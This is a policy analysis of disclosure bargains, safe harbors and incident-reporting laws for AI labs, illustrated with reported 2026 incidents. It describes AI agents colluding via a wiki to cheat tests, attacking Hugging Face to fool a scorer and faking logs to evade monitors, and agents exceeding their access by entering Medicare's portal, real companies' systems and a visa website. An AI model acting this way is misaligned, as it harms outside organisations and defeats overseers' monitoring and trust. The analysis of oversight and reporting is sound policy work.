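# Could Offering Protection Get AI Labs to Publish Their Safety Findings?

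## What a disclosure bargain is

A disclosure bargain gives a firm a legal or commercial benefit on condition that it discloses specified information. The oldest example is the patent, which gives an inventor sole rights to an invention for some years in exchange for publishing how it works. In AI policy, the firms are labs, meaning the companies that develop the most capable models, and the information is their safety findings. A safety finding is anything a lab learns about the dangers of its own systems, whether from a failure, a near miss, a test result or a new way of testing. Legislators and researchers have drafted disclosure bargains for AI, but no government has fully tried one, so the arguments rely heavily on evidence from other industries and on what labs have disclosed without any bargain.

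One such disclosure came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and runs classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). A flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got hired at one of these vendors.

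Anthropic then used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to scan every human message from those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

At that point the company could choose whom to tell. Telling nobody would have no immediate consequences for it, but would leave any other lab with the same hole exposed. It could warn its rivals privately, or go to a regulator, which can make other labs check but can also punish. Or it could tell the public, including journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers. Anthropic published on 14 August 2026, partly, it said, to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that much of what the company revealed was information "that it did not have to disclose". A bargain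 matters for labs that would have kept such information to themselves.

### The findings and who would use them

The most familiar safety findings are incidents, in which an AI system does harm, and near misses, in which it could have done harm but did not. The filter gap was a near miss, as far as anyone knows. Regulators can use reports of these events to decide what to investigate, other labs can check for the same fault, and injured people can learn that an AI system played a part in their injuries.

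Official definitions of an AI incident tend to leave out near misses. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU's AI Act both count only harm that has occurred. California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Three require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Eleven months without filters, with no known victim and no deceptive model, fits none of the four on a plain reading. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely run such systems.

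Labs also find failures in testing, before any outsider could encounter them. For example, a model might cheat on an evaluation or give dangerous help under pressure from a red team (people who attack the system on purpose). Businesses deciding whether to deploy the model would want to know about such failures, and so would researchers studying whether other models behave the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which a model departs from what its developers intended, along with six reports from the preceding six months.

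Evaluation methods are a different sort of knowledge, which other labs and outside auditors could use immediately. *Deviant Machines* (2026) gives an example of how much a method matters. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that the company later recovered by replicating the attacker's decoding. A lab that publishes a better method has little to fear from a lawsuit but gives up an advantage over competitors, so a promise of legal protection is unlikely to persuade it to publish.

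### What a lab risks by writing a finding down

Most claims over an injury would allege negligence, meaning that the defendant owed others reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused harm. The hard part is deciding what care is reasonable. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that US courts often look to the customs of a trade, but custom does not settle the matter. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake. The same reasoning would count against a lab that knew of a hole in its filters and could have closed it cheaply. It would also apply to the lab's competitors once the hole became public, since they could no longer argue that nobody had thought of it.

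Product liability law holds manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. For some defects, a US plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Claims over a bad design or a missing warning usually depend on what the maker knew or could reasonably have done. How far this law covers AI models is unsettled. In comments collected for *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), one commenter said that legal experts were divided on the question.

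A regulator can act against a firm for breaking a rule without an injured plaintiff, and the remedy can go beyond a fine. For example, the Federal Trade Commission has in some cases made companies destroy algorithms they built from unlawfully obtained data.

A lab's written records affect these risks through discovery, the power of a party to a lawsuit to demand relevant documents from the other side. In the United States, this includes internal test results, incident reviews and staff messages. Even if a lab tells nobody about a finding, an opponent may later read the document that records it, and the surest way to avoid that is never to write it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and cites cyber insurance as a field where this already happens. Kierans and colleagues expect the reverse for responsible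 developers, whose records can reduce their legal exposure by showing due care. The two claims are compatible because a thorough record helps a lab that acted on its findings but hurts one that did not.

The public has a stake in those records too. NTIA noted that people harmed by AI systems often cannot prove, or even recognize, that AI caused the harm, and that disclosure helps them decide whether to sue. Any rule that protects labs from legal risk for what they write may make it harder for these people to bring a claim.

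### What a lab can get in return

A safe harbor protects a firm from specified legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, a firm that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

AI policy writing also uses the phrase in a different sense, to mean protection for outsiders who probe a lab's systems in good faith. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses it this way, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise favors safe harbors for third-party evaluators. Support for protecting these outsiders is not evidence of support for shielding labs. Among the few commenters who raised the subject with NTIA, a number wanted protection for researchers, while some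 doubted that AI companies should be protected at all for harms their systems cause.

Protections for the lab itself differ a great deal in strength, and proposals often blur them.

| Protection | Can a court or regulator still punish the conduct? | What happens to the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | No, within the limits of the rule | The lab can release it without fear of the penalties that the rule covers |
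| Use protection | Yes, on other evidence | Opponents may see it but may not use it as evidence against the lab |
| Privilege | Yes, on other evidence | Opponents may neither demand it nor use it in a lawsuit |
| Confidentiality | Yes | The body that receives it keeps it from the public, though a court may be able to order its release |

Suppose one of the 133 million unfiltered exchanges had helped somebody make a poison, and the survivors sued. Under full immunity, they would lose however careless Anthropic had been. Under use protection, they could not use the company's own account as evidence, but they could use it to decide where to look, and then prove the gap from raw transcripts and engineers' testimony. Privilege would prevent them from using the account even as a guide. A firm that publishes a privileged document also usually gives up the privilege, which is a drawback for anyone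 who wants findings made public. Confidentiality alone would not block the suit, but the survivors might never learn that they could sue.

Exclusivity is a period in which only the discloser may use or profit from an invention or a set of data. It suits evaluation methods, which labs worry that rivals will copy. It gives labs no reason to disclose incidents, because they have no use for sole rights to a failure. Even for methods, it has the drawback that other labs must pay for a better safety test or do without it until the period ends.

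Regulatory credit is favorable treatment, such as faster review, fewer inspections or a smaller penalty, that a regulator gives a firm for disclosing or testing. Its value depends on how much regulation there is to relax. Faster review doesn't help a lab that can release a model without any review. Smaller penalties overlap with safe harbor, because a statute can promise them in advance or an agency can grant them case by case.

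A government can also mandate disclosure and offer nothing in return. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A mandate binds even labs that would refuse a bargain, but it covers only the events the statute names. A law can also combine the two, for instance by requiring a report and barring its use as evidence.

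### Publication and confidential reporting

In 2026, OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they traded tips on cheating on tests OpenAI was giving them. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The European Commission then said it had received an incident report from the company but would not say when, so a regulator may have known before the public did. It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the episode at all. The company had signed an EU code with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* judged that the episode fitted neither category cleanly.

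"Disclosure" can mean publication, which makes a finding available to everyone, or confidential reporting, which delivers it to a report holder. The report holder is the body that receives and keeps reports, and it may or may not be the regulator that punishes. Many programs with a reputation for success, including aviation's, achieved only confidential reporting and release at most a version without names. That can be enough to fix a hazard if the report holder spots the pattern and warns the industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar system for AI, a government database that takes voluntary, anonymized reports and returns trend analysis and bulletins on good practice. But outside researchers can't check a finding that is reported confidentially, and injured people can't use it to sue. A confidential report would have served Anthropic's stated purpose, getting other developers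 to look for the same gap, only if the report holder had passed the warning on.

### Four tests of a bargain

Four questions apply to any disclosure bargain. Does it bring out findings that would otherwise stay hidden? Are those findings the serious ones? Does anyone act on them? Does the protection make those it covers less careful?

A disclosure bargain should be judged by what firms release because of the legal benefit that they would not have released anyway, so a count of reports cannot show whether it brings out hidden findings. Anthropic published the filter gap and OpenAI published its six reports without a bargain, and offering a benefit for either would have produced no new disclosure. *Deviant Machines* borrows the criminological term "dark figure," which refers to offenses that never enter the record. Part of AI's dark figure is hidden from the labs as well. OpenAI's monitors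 covered 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. Rewarding disclosure will not bring out problems the labs have not noticed, but making systematic auditing a condition of the benefit might.

Outsiders can't easily judge how serious an incident is, because only the lab knows what it held back. Anthropic redacted one incident entirely from its August report. The company had asked one of its own Claude models to review the draft, and The Next Web reports that the model rated the missing incident among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended. thezvi approved of the report on the condition that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The exclusion for serious cases keeps safe harbors from excusing grave misconduct, but it can also remove the incentive to report what outsiders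 most need to know.

Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting incident reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. Somebody has to work out the cause and change a practice. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards after Anthropic's disclosure. Other labs may have checked theirs privately, but the public record does not show whether they did.

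Whether protection would make labs less careful depends on how much the threat of liability makes them careful now. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for a US nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as a model for encouraging labs to adopt rigorous safety standards. They concede that the cap does not limit the harm an accident could do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification. Protection is worth most to a lab that faces a real threat of lawsuits, but lifting the threat is also most likely to make such a lab careless. No drafting removes this conflict completely, though use protection eases it more than immunity does. If a lab would never have written a report without the promise of protection, a plaintiff who cannot use the report is no worse off for evidence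 than if the promise had not been made.

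## What AI labs disclosed in 2026 and what followed

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accessed outside organizations' systems while being trained or tested. US law offered the labs nothing in return for disclosing these incidents and barely required them to. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, judge that no such incident has clearly met the reporting threshold in state law. The labs' conduct is therefore a rough baseline that an offer of protection in exchange for disclosure would have to improve on. The incidents differ in several ways, including how much the victim already knew, so comparing them can only suggest why one disclosure came sooner than another.

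| Incident | Who found it | Who told the affected organization | Who made it public | Time from first event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI, 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI, 10 September | Australian government, by 24 September | About 14 weeks |
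| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems, May | Irregular, an outside tester, by late July | Google | A newspaper, then Google, 18 September | About 4 months |
| Anthropic model's visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, October | About 5 months |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside the company on 19 July, and on 20 July staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials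 among files the agents had stored. The two companies compared evidence and realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident a day later.

In that first statement, published one day after discovery, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. That was fast, but OpenAI's part would probably have come out anyway, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and had filed a complaint with law enforcement. The speed is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI volunteers when nobody else is investigating.

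OpenAI had missed several chances to catch the problem. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were again passing messages, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal software store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, made fixes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The activity that eventually reached Hugging Face's systems began the next day.

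OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders of incident response had not understood what the messages between agents meant. Warning other labs in June would have been more useful than publishing a post-mortem in August, but the staff who could have written the warning did not recognize what they had seen.

OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

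The investigators also revised the explanation for the break-in. In July, OpenAI had said the agents broke in to get the answers to their test. After studying transcripts of the agents' work, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A lab that relied on the July explanation might secure its answer files but leave its scorer exposed.

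The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but the investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The narrow scope was a bigger limit than the redactions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. They were not asked to examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. For those, the public has OpenAI's report, which the investigators did not see before publication or set out to check.

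### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, appears to have noticed. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only later, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

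OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after its security team learned of it. The team already knew when the company published its 37-page report on Hugging Face on 26 August. The email to Services Australia concerned a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later in a routine sweep. OpenAI offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

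Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the Australian government then announced the breach itself and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response. Like OpenAI, government staff had wanted to control the timing, and they had worried in their messages that the company would go public before the government was ready.

On 28 September, OpenAI apologized in a post titled *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. On 6 October, it conceded to Australian lawmakers that it had botched the handling of the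 incident, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

OpenAI had shared preliminary findings in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. That attack was larger and called for a more urgent warning, which may explain why OpenAI acted differently in August. But Hugging Face had already gone public in July, while in August nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to ask about.

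### Four labs and one faulty test

Irregular, which tests models for several labs, ran exercises in which a model had to retrieve information from a fictional company. The company's name matched a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake. In May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. Google says the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Irregular says all the relevant labs heard about the problem in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

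The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular. These cases are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in 2026, because all four US labs had the same tester and the same underlying fault. The other three labs waited less time than Google to disclose. A fear of lawsuits common to all four cannot explain that difference, although their lawyers may have judged the risk differently.

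Google had an argument for saying nothing. It said that the incidents had caused no damage and that it did not consider them a case of misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular had also described the fault in its own report, so other testers could learn from it without Google's help. But outsiders did not know how many companies Gemini had reached or what it had done there.

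### Anthropic's visa applications

An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government and disclosed it in October, along with several other unintended actions by its models.

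This is the best example among the four incidents of a finding that might have stayed hidden. Incomplete applications are easy to overlook, and the department may never have asked who sent them. But Anthropic published soon after the criticism of OpenAI in Australia, so it may have acted under some pressure.

In another episode, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A legal benefit for disclosing could therefore have shortened only the last week or two.

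### What disclosure cost

Several governments responded with inquiries. In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic, which had filed to sell shares to the public, warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Companies that file to go public must tell investors about serious risks, so the warning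 does not mean Anthropic expected these outcomes.

The FTC began its inquiry in the summer, so Anthropic's October disclosures cannot have prompted it. Staying silent would not have fully protected a lab either, because in a deception case the agency compares a company's claims with its conduct, and it can demand internal incident reviews whether or not the company has published them. Still, the two labs that the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed had both published long accounts of their own incidents. The subpoenas may only reflect the number or seriousness of those incidents, but a lawyer at another lab could easily conclude that publishing attracts them.

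Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats promised at a hearing on 2 December to investigate AI companies from January and seek new rules. Three members from both parties had already outlined a bill that would make labs publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had suggested making developers criminally liable when their agents hack. The current computer crime statute requires intent, and in many of the reported cases no human had told the agent to break in. Other Republicans preferred to use existing law, and one witness called for more aggressive action by agencies such as the FTC. The proposals for new law and for tougher enforcement of existing law would both increase a lab's legal risk.

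The reaction abroad was similar. Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the EU's AI Office opened an investigation after judging OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient. The leaders of a White House task force responded to the visa case by warning labs against "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

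Some of this damage followed from the incidents themselves and would have arisen however they came to light. But in Australia, much of the damage to OpenAI came from waiting a month to disclose and from which inbox it sent the disclosure to. Avoiding that kind of damage is a reason to disclose early, but only if the lab expects somebody to find out eventually.

### Why labs held back

OpenAI said its delay over Medicare was due to wanting to finish investigating, which is the only motive a lab has admitted for any of the four incidents in the table. The explanation has some merit, because a review of billions of runs takes time and the July account of why agents attacked Hugging Face shows that early findings can be wrong. But it is also the least embarrassing reason a lab could give, and a lab does not need a complete investigation to tell a victim that somebody has been in its systems.

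The best evidence that competition motivates labs to withhold findings comes from an assessment of research progress. In November, METR (2026) published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

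That reason can be commercial, or it can be a worry that a faster race would be more dangerous. The redactions would look the same either way, and outsiders have METR's conclusion but little of the evidence for it. They had reason to want more, because METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts of a failure, while Anthropic held back evidence about how quickly its research was advancing. This contrast is suggestive, though it involves two different labs.

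Security concerns explain only some of the delays. OpenAI privately told the maker of the software store about a flaw on 6 July and promised the public more detail on such flaws only after it completed its investigation. This is ordinary practice, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The same concern was a reason to keep the weakness in the Medicare portal from the public until Services Australia had dealt with it, but Services Australia itself needed to be told so that it could make the repair.

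The evidence that labs held back findings to protect their reputations comes from the timing of their disclosures. Google confirmed the Gemini incidents after the press had them, and OpenAI confirmed its agents' use of a German wiki when Reuters reported on it. A company avoiding bad publicity would act this way, but so would one that thought the event too minor to announce. Companies seldom write down that they are protecting their image, so better evidence may never appear.

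This record contains little evidence that labs feared legal consequences, though such fear would be understandable. No lab publicly gave fear of lawsuits as its reason in any of the four cases, but saying so would itself help a plaintiff. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and it describes the experts as retained to assist counsel. Companies often use that arrangement to bring an investigation under legal privilege, though it has other uses.

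Some evidence suggests that labs will publish damaging findings without protection. OpenAI's technical report, published with no promise of protection, includes the advice of 27 June that the evaluation need not stop, which is the sort of fact a negligence lawyer would look for. However, OpenAI published the report before the FTC confirmed its subpoenas, and labs may be more guarded now that they have seen them.

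A liability shield would address the legal motive. Labs might also give first notice of an incident sooner, because they would have less need to perfect an account that nobody could use against them in court. Customers and journalists would still judge a published report just as harshly, so labs worried about their reputation would need confidentiality instead. Labs with security concerns need a safe place to send details of a flaw until somebody has fixed it. Anthropic would probably have made the same redactions under any shield, since its stated concern was other developers, not plaintiffs.

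The known incidents are too few to show how much labs withhold for these reasons. Hugging Face caught an intrusion that OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI found one that Services Australia had missed. Since a lab or the affected organization can miss an intrusion that the other finds, there are probably some that neither has found. Labs may also have found others and not disclosed them. A lab that publishes fewer incidents isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion by reviewing old runs, and a lab that never does this will have less to report.

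## What AI incident reporting laws have drawn out

A government can order labs to report their safety findings. California was the first US state to do so, with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later, and the EU's AI Act also requires reporting. If these mandates worked well, there would be little reason to offer labs legal protection in exchange for disclosure. So far the public has learned very little through them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public had learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the labs themselves.

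### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, four kinds of event qualify:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or bodily injury results.
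- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

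The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Reports under the 24-hour deadline go to an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

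California gives labs some protection in return. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the annual summary that the office must produce from 1 January 2027 will contain only anonymized totals and descriptions. The exemption keeps reports from journalists but doesn't by itself stop the Attorney General from acting on their contents. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

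New York and Illinois copied most of this, including the definitions. Illinois's legislature sent SB 315 to the governor in June 2026, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reported in October that all three states had enacted their laws. One major difference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is that only Illinois will require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

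Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta explain that the definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches also count. Labs that sign the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI did, also accept specific deadlines.

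| Law | In force | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
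| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office can enforce from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of yearly sales |

### What labs have reported

California's SB 53 did not cover the year's most prominent incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The attack caused no known death or injury and no known damage approaching $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied.

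Whether the incident fits that category is less clear than the official's answer suggests. The statute excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that the agents were deceiving OpenAI's monitors. The only remaining question would then be whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The lab is the first to judge that, and it has an interest in answering no.

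The public does not know how many reports California has received, and may not find out until the first annual summary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the summary shows no incidents, outsiders will not be able to tell whether labs had none or did not report them. Even so, the state's Attorney General has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

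The EU has received more. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the incidents involving Hugging Face and, according to the Commission, the German wiki. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

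The two reports are weak evidence that the EU's mandate works. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident so quickly that the AI Office would have found out without a report, and the wiki report may have arrived only after journalists started asking questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both labs formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In December the Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, though news outlets have called this an investigation. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's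 sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

Those proceedings may fail. The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The reporting duty is therefore vague, and a lab's lawyer might conclude, as with the FTC subpoenas, that disclosure invites questions.

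### The White House directive

On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. The directive followed Anthropic's disclosure that its model had filed visa applications on a government website. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the directive as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over the labs. Stan reported that the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

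The directive probably doesn't bind anyone. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, calls the new duty mandatory but adds that the administration has specified no enforcement process or penalties. A White House body generally needs authority from Congress to punish a company for failing to report. In September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad federal requirement for labs to disclose dangerous model behavior. Seven weeks after the directive, Fischer and Presta still found none that clearly covered breakouts.

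Some general laws apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Merken and Scarcella point out that a lab that finds alarming behavior in testing may fall outside all of these rules.

Labs may comply with the directive anyway, since the administration has other ways to make trouble for them. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that by November the task force was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for labs that report incidents. This suggests that the task force didn't expect the directive to be enough.

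### Definitions that leave out near misses

Better drafting could fix much of the problem with definitions. A rule that made labs report whenever a model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three companies that Gemini entered. GovAI recommends also covering near misses and any incident during training, evaluation or internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise counts near misses as incidents.

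A broader definition, though, depends more on the lab's judgment. Anthropic's eleven months without bioweapon filters for contractors could have led to harm, but so could thousands of ordinary software faults. A bargain that rewards reporting has an advantage here because legislators do not have to foresee the event. It also gives a lab a reason to argue that a doubtful case qualifies, whereas a mandate gives it a reason to argue the opposite.

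Politics has been the main obstacle to better drafting. SB 53's sponsors narrowed the bill to address opposition. According to Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) staff, they limited some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Several trade groups still opposed the bill or wanted further amendments, although Anthropic supported it. On a separate California bill about AI in critical infrastructure, the committee's staff observed that removing the incident reporting system seemed to have resolved the industry's main concern.

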